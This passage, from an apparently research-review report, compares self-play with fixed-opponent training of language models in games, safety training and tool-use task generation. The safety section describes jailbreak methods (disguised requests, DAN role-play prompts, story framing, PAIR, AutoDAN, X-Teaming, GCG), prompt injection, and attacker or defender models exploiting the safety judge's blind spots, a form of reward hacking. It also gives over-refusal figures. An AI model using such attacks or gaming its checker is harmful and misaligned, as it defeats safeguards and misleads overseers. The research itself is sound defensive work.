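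The researchers then tested each agent over 1,000 games per setting. For noughts and crosses and Connect Four, a score of 0 in the table means losing every game, 50 means breaking even and 100 means winning every game. Scores for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which the model plays both hands, are percentages of the maximum. The untrained model's scores and those against 1,000 simulations come from the paper's raw results, converted to the same scale.

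| Test | Untrained | Self-play | Fixed opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses, 100 simulations, moving first | 70.15 | 75.30 | 88.00 |
| The same, moving second | 18.55 | 32.10 | 41.95 |
| Noughts and crosses, 1,000 simulations, moving first | 31.30 | 36.10 | 31.10 |
| The same, moving second | 15.65 | 31.05 | 41.90 |
| Connect Four, 10 simulations, moving first | 26.90 | 30.65 | 20.35 |
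| The same, moving second | 4.40 | 14.85 | 5.65 |
| Mini Hanabi | 30.00 | 50.48 | 34.93 |
| Simple Hanabi | 13.88 | 29.75 | 12.22 |

The fixed-opponent agent got its best result, 88.00, against its training opponent. The self-play agent had never played that opponent, so only its score against that player is held-out.

The fixed-opponent agent loses its advantage as first player against the stronger search. It scores 31.10, level with the untrained model, so its gain as first player depended on mistakes that the weaker search makes and the stronger one avoids. When it moves second, the agent scores 41.95 against the weaker search and 41.90 against the stronger, well ahead of self-play both times. It may have learned to set traps as first player and to block as second player, and blocking may work against any opponent.

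On Connect Four, the self-play agent leads by about ten points when moving first and nine when moving second. With 1,000 games, the error due to chance is less than two points per score, so these gaps are real for the two agents tested. Yuan and colleagues report one score for each kind of agent, so it is unknown whether the gaps would recur in new training runs.

The result looks milder than "overfitting" suggests when compared with the untrained model's scores. On most of the unfamiliar tests, training against a fixed opponent left scores roughly unchanged, while self-play improved them. The clear exception is Connect Four when the agent moves first, where the fixed-opponent agent scored about six and a half points below the untrained model.

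### Why an equilibrium opponent gives little signal

The second comparison used Kuhn poker, which is played with one jack, one queen and one king. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card. They then take turns passing or betting one more chip. A player who passes after a bet gives up the pot. Otherwise, the higher card wins.

Here the fixed opponent played an exact Nash equilibrium, a mix of moves that no opponent can exploit. In that sense it is the strongest possible expert, but an agent that trains against it learns very little about how to mix its own moves.

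Suppose the agent moves first and holds the jack, so its opponent holds the queen or the king with equal probability. At equilibrium, the second player always matches a bet with the king, and matches it with the queen one time in three. If the agent bluffs by betting, it loses two chips when the opponent matches and wins one when the opponent gives up:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-2) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tfrac{1}{3}(-2) + \tfrac{2}{3}(+1)\right] = -1$$

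If the agent passes instead, an opponent with the king bets and the agent folds, losing one chip. An opponent with the queen passes and wins with the higher card, so the agent again loses one chip. Passing therefore has an average payoff of −1 chip.

All the moves in any equilibrium mix earn the same average reward against an equilibrium opponent. If one earned more than another, a player would do better to drop the worse one, and the mix would not be an equilibrium. Any blend of these moves must therefore earn the same too, so an agent that always bluffs with the jack gets the same average reward as one that never does.

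How often an agent bluffs still matters a great deal against other opponents. A learning opponent would soon stop matching bets with the queen if the agent never bluffed, and would match more often if it always did. The agent's reward would depend on its bluffing only once the opponent adjusted in this way.

The informative-task share would not reveal the problem, because different cards lead to different rewards and most groups of games would therefore contain mixed results. These differences are noise for the choice between bluffing and passing, so they don't move the model consistently toward either one.

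Outright mistakes do lower the agent's average reward. Opening with a bet on the queen loses half a chip on average, compared with a third of a chip for passing, so the agent can learn to avoid it. Once the agent has stopped making such mistakes, the reward provides no further learning signal. The best possible average against this opponent is a loss of 1/18 of a chip moving first and a gain of 1/18 moving second. A training reward that stays near zero may therefore be fully saturated, even though it is far below the 0.9 of the solver-only search run.

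### Results at the poker table

The table gives the average chips won or lost per game of Kuhn poker in Yuan and colleagues' tests, again against the equilibrium player.

| Agent | Moving first | Moving second |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | −0.148 | −0.141 |
| Kuhn poker, self-play | −0.107 | −0.103 |
| Kuhn poker, fixed opponent | −0.114 | −0.117 |
| Noughts and crosses, self-play | −0.119 | −0.142 |
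| Noughts and crosses, fixed opponent | −0.146 | −0.090 |
| Best possible | −0.056 | +0.056 |

On the paper's 0–100 scale for Kuhn poker, the self-play agent scores 79.04 moving first and 22.49 moving second, compared with 76.19 and 15.64 for the agent trained against a fixed opponent. These gaps equal 0.007 and 0.014 chips per game, and chance alone could easily produce them. At least one chip changes hands in every game, so an average over 1,000 games has a standard error of at least 0.03 chips, and the standard error of the difference between two such averages is about 0.045. With errors this large, the test can't even establish that either agent improved on the untrained model.

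Of the two noughts-and-crosses agents, the self-play agent scores higher in the smaller poker game when moving first (74.15 to 63.15 on the paper's scale), and the fixed-opponent agent scores higher when moving second (28.84 to 3.42). The pattern is the same in Leduc hold'em, a larger poker game with six cards and two rounds of betting, where the self-play agent leads by 58.36 to 47.38 moving first and trails by 27.65 to 35.55 moving second. A player can lose 13 chips in a single hand of Leduc, and these gaps are about a tenth of a chip per game, so they are probably noise too.

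More games would help only up to a point, because an equilibrium opponent provides as little information in testing as in training. It wins the same amount from an agent that bluffs far too often as from one that bluffs correctly. Exploitability, the amount an ideal opponent could win by adapting to the agent, is a better measure. Researchers can calculate it exactly for a game as small as Kuhn poker, but Yuan and colleagues do not report it.

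Lanctot and colleagues found that the better training method in Leduc poker depended on the measure. Agents trained with a form of fictitious play ended up less exploitable than agents trained against mixtures of policies from a pool, but the pool-trained agents won more from a set of fixed players.

### Bad strategy or forfeited games

In *MARSHAL*, the agent trained against the Kuhn equilibrium player scored zero on every other game, which Yuan and colleagues call "a clear case of strategic mode collapse". The agent trained on Kuhn poker through self-play scored 69.85 when moving first at noughts and crosses.

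The raw results suggest instead that the agent was forfeiting. It lost every game of noughts and crosses and Connect Four, whether it moved first or second and at every strength of opponent. Even careless legal play should produce an occasional draw, and the untrained model won more often than it lost when moving first against the weaker noughts-and-crosses search. Under the rules given in the prompts for these games, a response in the wrong format loses immediately.

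The other games fit the same account. In Hanabi, a malformed response costs the players all their lives and ends the game with no points, and the agent scored exactly 0. In Leduc it lost 1.124 chips per game moving first and 1.003 moving second, close to the one chip that each player puts in at the start. (Zero on the paper's Leduc scale is simply the worst result that any agent produced, which was this one's.)

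The model kept its general ability to reason. After training, its score fell from 87.6 to 86.2 on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, and from 94.6 to 94.0 on the easier GSM8K.

So malformed or illegal moves are the most likely cause, though Yuan and colleagues don't report the number of forfeits, which would confirm or rule this out. Training on Kuhn poker could lead to such moves because its only two legal answers, pass and bet, are illegal in all the other games. A model with a strong habit of giving one of them would forfeit every other game. But the self-play agent practised the same two answers and could still play other games, so the small set of moves can't be the whole cause.

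The weak signal from the equilibrium opponent may have contributed. Training also gave a bonus of up to 0.5 per turn for short responses, which is more than the sixth of a chip an agent saves by not betting the queen. Such side rewards could have shaped much of the agent's behavior. Nobody has tested this, and the result could also come from a single bad run. A simple check would be to restrict the agent to legal moves and see whether it still lost every game.

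If the agent was forfeiting, it did fail to generalize, but the zeros are not evidence about its strategy. The noughts-and-crosses agent's Connect Four result is better evidence that training against one expert player limits what an agent learns.

### From games to reasoning tests

Researchers have also compared self-play with fixed opponents on tests that involve no games. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model without instruction tuning, on Kuhn poker for 400 steps. The model played against itself, a player making random moves, or one of two frozen language models, Mistral-Small-3 and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite. The researchers then measured its average score on eight mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks.

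Training against an opponent that played random moves collapsed. The table compares the other results with single-agent reasoning scores from Yuan and colleagues. Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, because the Yuan averages cover seven benchmarks, some of which differ from those used for the other results, and the two fixed-opponent averages were calculated from the individual scores.

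| Study | Game and fixed opponent | Untrained | Fixed opponent | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Kuhn poker, Mistral | 34.0 | 29.6 | 43.4 |
| Liu and colleagues | Kuhn poker, Gemini | 34.0 | 33.4 | 43.4 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Kuhn poker, equilibrium | 60.7 | 59.9 | 61.4 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Noughts and crosses, tree search | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.5 |

Liu and colleagues found that self-play beat fixed-opponent training by at least ten points. They repeated their main self-play experiment, which used three games, with three random seeds, and its average varied by only about half a point. They did not repeat the fixed-opponent runs, but those results would have to vary far more to explain the gap.

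The averages combine gains and losses on individual benchmarks. After training against Gemini, the model's score fell from 42.4 to 29.8 on AMC23, a set of competition mathematics problems, but rose from 47.2 to 55.5 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects.

Yuan and colleagues did not find this pattern. Their fixed-opponent agent for noughts and crosses has the highest average of all the agents they tested this way. Its lead over self-play comes partly from a ten-point difference on AIME 2024, which is only three more correct answers out of 30. That is too little evidence to conclude that the fixed opponent was better, but there is no sign that it did harm.

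Two differences in design may help explain the disagreement. Liu and colleagues started from a base model, which had more to gain, and did not penalize drift from it. Yuan and colleagues started from a trained reasoning model and kept a drift penalty, which limits both gains and damage.

Liu and colleagues attribute the weakness of training against a fixed opponent to the agent learning to exploit that opponent. Their agent's win rate against Gemini rose from 0% at step 16 to 37.5% at step 128 and 62.5% at step 384, whereas a self-play agent stayed between 50% and 53% against a slightly older copy of itself. But real improvement would also raise the win rate against Gemini. Their self-play agent trained on three games, which never trained against a Gemini model, reached 62.5% at Kuhn poker against the closely related Gemini-2.0-Flash. The win rates against the Gemini models may also be imprecise,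 since they are all multiples of 12.5%, which is consistent with only 8 or 16 games each.

The reward had not saturated either, since the agent was still losing more than a third of its games. The 0% win rate at step 16 suggests a different problem. An agent that loses every game gets almost no information about which of its moves were better, just as a search agent learns nothing from a question it always gets wrong. Self-play avoids this because the win rate starts near 50%. The fixed opponent may have hurt training because it was too strong at the beginning, and not only because it was predictable at the end.

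In self-play, Liu and colleagues keep a separate running average of the reward for each seat in each game, because one seat may have an advantage. Without these averages, the model stopped writing out its reasoning, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%. Strong reasoning scores also do not imply strong poker play. When Yuan and colleagues tested an agent trained by the *SPIRAL* method against the Kuhn equilibrium player, it lost 0.301 chips per game when moving first, about twice as much as their untrained model.

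### Opponents of matched strength

*Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (Zhang, Rong and colleagues, 2025) varied the strength of the opponent that Qwen2-7B-Instruct faced in six games, including Connect Four, Kuhn poker and Nim. The model played 1,000 games of each against one of eight opponents: a random player, itself, or a tree search with 5, 10, 100, 200, 500 or 1,000 simulations.

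The researchers trained the model after the games were over. For each move in each position, they calculated the share of games in which it led to a win. They first trained the model to imitate the moves that led to a win more than half the time, then to prefer those moves over the others.

Before training, the model won 56.59% of its games against the random player, about half against itself, 35.24% against the weakest tree search and 5.40% against the strongest. Games against itself produced the greatest variety of moves and the most even balance of good and bad ones. Training against itself raised its average win rate against four test opponents from 32.17% to 50.08%, more than training against any other opponent did.

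The test opponents were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the random player and the strongest tree search. Rival agents had trained against the last two, which if anything should have favoured those rivals. The self-play agent was still far from expert. It won 54.76% of its games against GPT-4 but only 10.57% against the tree search, which it never beat at Connect Four or Nim.

In the best method tested by Zhang and colleagues, which they call self-play, the model played an unchanged copy of itself, and the researchers trained it on the stored games. In this report's terms, that is fixed-opponent training, with an opponent that starts out as strong as the agent. Much of the benefit of self-play in games may therefore come from an even match, which a frozen opponent can also provide for a while. The match would become uneven as the agent improved, and a single round of training is too short to show what happens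 then.

To test whether the amount of data could explain the result, the researchers copied examples from games against the weakest tree search until there were as many as in self-play. Performance dropped. When they also balanced the good and bad moves, the win rate fell by a further 3%. The experiment shows that repeating examples doesn't help, but because copies add no new positions, it doesn't show whether more new games against the same opponent would.

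Zhang and colleagues also tried updating the opponent. They trained the agent a second time against the original model, then trained the resulting agent a third time against its predecessor. Results improved after the second round but fell slightly after the third, which the researchers attribute to overfitting from repeated training. Each round used only one past opponent, so it lacked the protection against overfitting that a mixture of opponents would give.

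Models learned more from imitating a strong player than from playing against one. Training the model to imitate the winning moves from games between two tree searches improved its win rate substantially, and the weakest search, with five simulations, gave the best results. A round of self-play afterwards raised its win rate against the strongest search by another 2.44 points. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in Kuhn poker, where a model that imitated a larger language model's winning games averaged 37.4 on the reasoning benchmarks. It scored higher than either agent trained against a frozen language model, but lower than self-play, which averaged 43.4.

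## Safety training: fixed attack prompts against a learning attacker

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but some users jailbreak the models by rewording a request until they get an answer. In safety training, the proposer is an attacker that writes such requests, and the solver is a defender that responds to them. The defender can train on a fixed list of requests or against an attacker that also learns.

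Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared these options in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. In their method, Self-RedTeam, first released in June 2025, one model alternates between the two roles.

### The reward for each role

Each round starts with a plain request from WildJailbreak, a public dataset. Half the requests are harmful and half are harmless. The attacker rewrites a harmful request so that its aim is less obvious, or a harmless one so that it looks suspicious but is still harmless. The defender then responds. Both reason before writing, and neither sees the other's reasoning. Half of the requests skip the attacker and reach the defender unchanged.

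A separate classifier, WildGuard, predicts whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal. The defender earns one reward for a harmless response and another for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one. The attacker gets the opposite rewards. If each reward is worth one point, the payoffs are as follows.

| Request | Response | Defender | Attacker |
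|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Safe answer without a refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Safe answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmful answer | 0 | 0 |

If every request were harmful, a defender that refused everything would earn the full two points each time. With an even mix of harmful and harmless requests, it would average one. The harmless requests also need to look suspicious, or the defender could just refuse every request that looks suspicious.

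The attacker could upset this balance by turning harmless requests into harmful ones, so it earns a bonus when the classifier puts the rewritten request in the same category as the original. Both roles also earn a reward for following the required format.

### A near-perfect score in training

Liu and colleagues trained only the defender, on static prompts, for the fixed-opponent comparison. This defender quickly reached near-perfect harmlessness in training, and it chose correctly between refusing and answering more often than the self-play defender. But the self-play defender did better on held-out attacks.

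The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The first three columns show the percentage of adversarial requests that drew a harmful answer. WildJailbreak's requests are disguised versions of plain ones, DAN prompts tell the model to play a character without restrictions, and HarmBench's attacks use many automated and human methods. The fourth column shows how often the model answered harmless requests that look like attacks, and the fifth shows its win rate against a reference model in ordinary conversation.

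| Training | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench | Harmless requests answered | Chat win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2 | 21.7 | 13.1 | 99.2 | 36.9 |
| Static prompts | 51.4 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 98.3 | 22.5 |
| Self-play | 27.2 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 95.5 | 21.0 |
| Static prompts, plus supervised | 50.5 | 10.4 | 8.4 | 98.8 | 35.5 |
| Self-play, plus supervised | 37.2 | 10.6 | 6.4 | 96.9 | 38.1 |

Liu and colleagues say that the static defender overfitted. It still gave fewer harmful answers than the untrained model on all three tests, though its gains were narrower than those from self-play. The scores show no sign of the rise and fall seen in the search experiment, but they were measured only after training, so they can't show whether the static defender had done better earlier.

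The last two rows add supervised training, in which the model also imitates 30,000 answers that its original version wrote to harmless prompts. This restores its conversational quality but reduces the safety gain from self-play. The gap on WildJailbreak shrinks from 24 points to 13, and the gap on DAN disappears. The pattern is similar for the other models. All figures below include supervised training.

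| Model | WildJailbreak, static | WildJailbreak, self-play | DAN, static | DAN, self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.5 | 53.9 | 32.8 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6 | 48.9 | 21.4 | 22.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.5 | 37.2 | 10.4 | 10.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9 | 21.4 | 23.0 | 23.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety behaviour removed | 43.2 | 24.0 | 45.2 | 39.6 |

Self-play helps every model on WildJailbreak but only one on DAN. The training requests came from WildJailbreak, so its disguised requests are probably closer than DAN's to what the attacker writes.

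A more serious weakness is that the static defender may never have practised on disguised requests. Liu and colleagues say it trained on "static attack datasets", but the training data they describe contains only plain requests, harmful and harmless. It did learn to handle plain requests, giving harmful answers to only 0.5% of those in HarmBench, the same as the self-play defender. The gap between the defenders could therefore come from practice on disguised requests, whether or not the attacker learns. Self-play also provided 50% more training examples.

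### A fixed attacker that still rewrites requests

A better control keeps the attacker but stops it from improving. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) runs this test on Qwen2.5-7B. Its method, AdvGame, trains the attacker and defender as separate models. A judge picks the better of two responses, and each model learns to prefer the winning choice. In the fixed-attacker version, the attacker learned only to write in the right format, not to succeed at its attacks.

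The table shows the percentage of adversarial requests that drew a harmful answer, with GPT-4o judging the answers.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| Fixed attacker | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Learning attacker | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Learning attacker, judge scores each response separately | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| Learning attacker, no averaging of weights | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

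Training against a fixed attacker produced 53 of the 61 points of improvement on WildJailbreak. A learning attacker added the other 8, cutting the remaining failures by about half. Two other design choices mattered more than the learning attacker: having the judge compare responses, and generating training examples from a running average of recent model weights, which makes training steadier.

OpenAI ran a similar comparison for prompt injection, in which an attacker's text tries to override instructions that should take priority. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained a small GPT-5-series defender against three kinds of attacker. The first was a frozen model, the second was a frozen model that could try attacks on the defender before submitting one, and the third learned through self-play. The defender's resistance to held-out attacks rose fastest and ended highest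 when it trained against the learning attacker. The second attacker is a demanding control because it can fit each attack to the current defender.

Wallace and colleagues later used attacks from GPT-Red, their largest trained attacker, to help train GPT-5.6. On one difficult class of injection, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. GPT-5.1 had received substantial robustness training, but not against a strong automated attacker. But the two models also differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a learning attacker.

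A learning attacker still needs to succeed sometimes. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that when both models start without adversarial training, the defender dominates because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. The defender's rewards then barely vary, so the researchers trained the attacker first. With this initial training, the defender gave harmful answers to 21.8% of WildJailbreak's attacks on average, compared with 32.1% without it.

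Those averages are each over three training runs, with standard deviations of 16.9 and 5.4 points, so the 10-point difference is uncertain. Single-run comparisons in this area also call for caution, especially when the gap is only a few points.

### Attackers that settle on one tactic

Liu and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, training an attacker against a frozen defender. They sampled about 250 attacks from late in training and had GPT-4o sort them into 35 tactics. One tactic, setting the request inside a detailed story, accounted for 86.3% of the attacks. Under self-play, no tactic exceeded 30%.

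They summarize the spread of attacks across tactics as an effective number of tactics, 2^*H*, where *H* is the entropy of the distribution in bits. This number is 1 if all attacks use one tactic and 8 if they are spread evenly over eight. It was 1.9 against the frozen defender and 4.6 under self-play.

The attacker's success rate against the frozen defender stayed high, so it didn't show that the attacks were becoming less varied. The rate was also partly inflated, because only about 60% of the attacker's rewritten requests stayed in the same category as the original.

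Wallace and colleagues saw the same problem. Attackers trained alone did well mainly against the defender they had trained on, and more often settled on a few tactics. But self-play against a single learning defender often narrowed the attacks too. Training against many defenders with different strengths worked better. In one run, an attacker faced nine frozen defenders and found attacks that often worked on one but not on others. Much of the variety may therefore come from facing several opponents, as with the pools of past players in games, even if none of them is learning.

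In Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiments, the attacks became less varied even though the defender was learning. Two techniques for preserving entropy didn't fix this. One slightly increased the variety of attacks but was hard to tune, and the other stabilized the choice of tokens without changing the dominant tactic. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the narrow range of attacks may explain why their defenders still gave harmful answers to about a quarter of DAN prompts.

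### More training time, and some extra refusals

Without supervised training, self-play took 44–48% longer than training on static prompts, which roughly matches the 50% more examples it used. With supervised training, the times were nearly equal for Llama-3.1-8B, but self-play took about 15% longer for Qwen2.5-7B.

The self-play defender also refuses more harmless requests. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it answered 95.5% of harmless adversarial requests, compared with 98.3% for the static defender. This 2.8-point difference is small compared with the 24-point reduction in harmful answers on WildJailbreak, and extra refusals alone are unlikely to explain that reduction. The gap was larger for Llama-3.1-8B, which answered 85.2% of such requests after self-play and 95.2% after static training. Supervised training nearly closed that gap, bringing the rates to 93.6% and 94.1%, respectively.

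Using one model for both roles saves memory, but the roles can interfere. As the attacker, Llama-3.1-8B refused to write the attack 25% of the time, while the Qwen models almost never refused. Paulus and colleagues also argue that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted is therefore unsafe as a defender. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) keeps the two models separate because the roles' opposing goals pull shared weights in conflicting directions.

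### An equilibrium guarantee and its limits

Liu and colleagues support self-play with a theorem. They define a zero-sum game in which the attacker chooses a request *y*<sub>A</sub> and the defender a response *y*<sub>D</sub>:

$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\ \mathbb{E}[r(y_A,y_D)]$$

The attacker's strategy is π_A and the defender's is π_D. The reward *r* is −1 for an unsafe response and zero or more for a safe one, and a refusal always counts as safe. By the theorem, at a Nash equilibrium the defender responds safely to every possible request.

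The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at equilibrium the defender responds unsafely to some request. The attacker could send that request every time and hold the defender's reward to −1, so the defender's reward at equilibrium can be no higher than −1. But the defender could get at least zero by refusing everything. It would gain by switching, so the strategies were not an equilibrium.

This argument works if the defender always gives the same response to a given request. Language models usually choose at random among possible responses, and Wen and colleagues point out that the theorem then guarantees safety only on average. Suppose the attacker's best request gives the defender an average reward of 0.5. The defender responds to another request safely 80% of the time, earning 1, and unsafely 20% of the time, earning −1, for an average of 0.6. The attacker gains nothing by switching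 to that request, and the defender gains nothing by improving its response to a request it never receives, so the 20% rate of unsafe responses can persist.

Wen and colleagues close this gap with a stricter condition, subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must respond as well as possible even to requests the attacker never sends. Every response the defender gives is then safe, provided that every request has at least one safe response that earns zero or more. They add that finding such an equilibrium exactly is generally intractable for large language models.

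Both guarantees depend on the reward. In the payoff table above, a harmful answer to a harmless request earns 0, which counts as safe under the theorem. The theorem applies to the actual reward only if harmfulness carries more weight than correct refusal. The rewards for format and for preserving a request's category are also not part of the zero-sum game. Liu and colleagues treat them as soft constraints and argue that strong enough penalties keep the result close to the theoretical one.

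The larger problem is that the theorem describes an equilibrium but, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, does not guarantee that training reaches one. Two adapting players can cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and these runs stopped after 200 steps. The self-play defender's harmlessness in training settled near 100%, which Liu and colleagues consider consistent with the theorem's prediction. But the static defender also scored close to 100%, so this figure is weak evidence of how near either one came to equilibrium.

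### When the judge stays fixed

In self-play the attacker and defender both learn, but the judge, WildGuard, stays fixed, so both players can overfit to it. If WildGuard labels a kind of harmful answer as safe, the defender earns a reward for giving that answer. The attacker earns nothing for eliciting it, so the competition doesn't expose the error.

An attacker can win by exploiting the program that checks the defender's replies. In a harmless example from Wallace and colleagues, the defender had instructions not to use Unicode symbols, and an earlier attacker asked it to reply in Chinese. The checker counted the Chinese characters as a violation, so the attacker won. Bullwinkel and colleagues guard against a similar trick by the defender, giving it zero reward if it switches to a non-Latin script when the request is in English.

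Liu and colleagues tested whether their model had overfitted to its judge, WildGuard, as one of three replies to that concern. They retrained Qwen2.5-7B with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, and evaluated it with WildGuard. The retrained model did better than the WildGuard-trained version on 8 of 11 safety measures. If the original gains had come only from learning WildGuard's quirks, the retrained model should have lost them. This is good evidence against overfitting to one judge, though the two classifiers may share some blind spots.

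They also note that self-play reduced the success of adaptive attacks, as judged by other models. Finally, they reply that four benchmarks use predefined labels instead of a judge. This evidence is weaker because the labels describe the requests, and the evaluation still relies on a classifier to detect harmfulness or refusal in the model's responses.

Paulus and colleagues independently used GPT-4o as the judge to test a Qwen2.5-7B checkpoint that Liu and colleagues had supplied. Harmful answers on WildJailbreak fell from 69.6% before self-play to 41.1% after it. Much of the gain therefore remains under a different judge. On DAN the rate stayed at 36.3%, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported a fall from 39.0% to 22.2%.

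The form of the judge's verdict also matters. Paulus and colleagues attribute the poor results of scoring each response separately to models exploiting errors in the scores. They think this is harder when the judge compares two responses. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), which also uses one model for both roles, has a judge rate each response separately from 1 to 5.

### Attacks that adapt to the trained defender

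A fixed test set can miss weaknesses that a determined attacker would find. Liu and colleagues therefore ran three methods that search for attacks on each trained model. PAIR repeatedly rewrites a request based on the model's responses, AutoDAN evolves a population of prompts, and X-Teaming plans a conversation over several turns. The table shows each method's success rate, in percent, before and after self-play with supervised training.

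| Model | PAIR | AutoDAN | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 29.7 → 14.8 | 51.8 → 45.2 | 88 → 62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.5 → 18.5 | 55.5 → 33.6 | 88 → 80 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 21.8 → 10.8 | 17.0 → 10.5 | 76 → 66 |

Every rate fell, but X-Teaming still succeeded on 62–80% of its goals. The self-play attacker sends only one message per round, so the defender never trained on attacks that build up over a conversation. X-Teaming was also tested on only 50 harmful goals, so the drop from 88% to 80% is a difference of four goals.

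Liu and colleagues did not run these attacks on the static defender, so the results don't show whether a learning attacker gives better protection against them. Using their own set-up, Paulus and colleagues found higher attack success rates against the self-play model, including 37.2% for PAIR on Qwen2.5-7B. PAIR succeeded only 7.2% of the time against their AdvGame defender, but GCG succeeded 25.3% of the time. GCG uses the model's internal gradients to build strings of often unreadable text. AdvGame's attacker writes only readable text, so its defender wasn't trained against such strings.

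## Tool use and coding: frozen and learning task generators, critics and testers

Generated tasks are easier to check in tool use and coding than in safety training, because a program can compare a tool call with the correct one or run code to see whether it works, while deciding whether a response is safe takes judgement. A task that is easy to check may still not be worth practising, and several groups have tested whether the generator has to keep learning in order to write useful tasks.

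### A generator of tool-calling tasks

A tool call names a function and fills in its arguments, such as a flight search with a date and a destination. In *Tool-R0*, Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained small models to make such calls without human-written tasks. Two copies of the same model serve as generator (the proposer) and solver. The copies have separate weights, unlike the two roles in Search Self-play.

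Each task consists of a user's request, a list of available tools and the correct call. The generator's prompt fixes the subject area, the number of tools and the number of calls, which keeps the tasks from all looking alike. Training runs for three rounds:

1. The generator trains on 2,000 tasks of its own while the solver stays frozen.
2. The generator, now frozen, writes 10,000 candidate tasks.
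3. A validity filter removes near-duplicates and tasks on which the solver's attempts don't consistently match the answer key. It keeps 2,000 tasks of mixed difficulty.
4. The solver trains on those tasks, starting with the easier ones.

Within a round, then, the solver faces a fixed set of tasks. The two models adapt to each other only between rounds.

The generator earns rewards for correct formatting and for consistency: the answer must use a listed tool, supply every required argument, and take its values from the request. It also earns a reward for coherence, which the solver rates from 1 to 5, and one for difficulty. To measure difficulty, the solver attempts the task eight times. The reward is 1 if the solve rate lies between 0.25 and 0.75, and 0 if every attempt fails. Otherwise it is

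$$\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2(0.12)^2}\right)$$

where *d* is the distance from the nearer edge of that range. One success in eight earns 0.58, as do seven, while eight in eight earns only 0.11.

The solver gets partial credit for choosing the right tool, argument names and values, and loses some credit for unnecessary calls. It can therefore learn through GRPO even from a group in which no attempt is completely correct.

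### Freezing the generator

In the fixed-opponent version, the generator is never trained and writes all its tasks from the prompt alone. The table shows Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's average accuracy on five tool-calling benchmarks.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 24.85 |
| Both roles share weights | 30.42 |
| Frozen generator | 41.65 |
| Learning generator, no difficulty reward | 43.54 |
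| Learning generator, difficulty reward with abrupt cut-offs | 44.10 |
| Full method | 47.84 |

With a frozen generator, the solver gains 16.8 points, 6.2 fewer than the 23.0 it gains with the full method. Most of this difference seems to come from training the generator to produce tasks of the right difficulty. Training it without the difficulty reward adds only 1.9 points over freezing it, and including that reward adds another 4.3.

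This comparison is cleaner than the one in Search Self-play, where the tested model also practised searching as the proposer. Here the generator and solver have separate weights and the solver never writes tasks, so the gap reflects the tasks it received, apart from any chance variation between single runs. Sharing weights reduced performance more than freezing the generator did, which Acikgoz and colleagues attribute to the two roles pulling the same weights in conflicting directions.

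The versions with frozen and learning generators probably trained on the same number of tasks, since the researchers describe freezing as the only change and the filter keeps 2,000 tasks per round. The learning version used more compute because its generator needs its own training, including eight solver attempts at each task it proposes. If the frozen version kept the same filter, the filter still sorted tasks by the current solver's success rate, so the difficulty of the training set could have changed with the solver even though the generator stayed the same.

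In the full run, the generator's difficulty reward rose from 0.1 to 0.4 between the first and second rounds and then levelled off (elsewhere the paper gives the later value as 0.5). Acikgoz and colleagues conclude that the tasks got harder until they reached the limit of the solver's ability. The increase alone doesn't establish that, because the reward measures closeness to a target range and would also rise if the generator stopped writing impossible tasks. But two published examples support their conclusion. A first-round task has one sentence, one tool and one call, while a third-round task has five constraints and needs two calls, one to book a flight and one to book a hotel for after it lands.

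Tasks may still have been getting harder during the plateau, because a generator that keeps pace with an improving solver earns a constant reward. But over five rounds, the smaller models' accuracy as solvers typically peaked around the third and then levelled off or fell, while a 3-billion-parameter model kept improving.

Acikgoz and colleagues also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on four curated datasets. Average scores ranged from 43.60 to 46.06, and the smallest dataset, with 4,000 examples, did best. The comparison did not match compute or the number of tasks. The datasets had up to 210,000 examples, while the full method used about 6,000 generated tasks. Still, every curated dataset beat the frozen generator, and the best came within two points of the learning generator, so a fixed source of tasks can work well if the tasks are good.

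### Rewarding a target solve rate

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, built the generator's reward around a single target. Their simulator, a 7-billion-parameter model, writes variations of existing tasks for an agent of the same size. If the agent solves a share *p* of a batch, the simulator earns

$$R = e^{-\beta(p-\alpha)^2}$$

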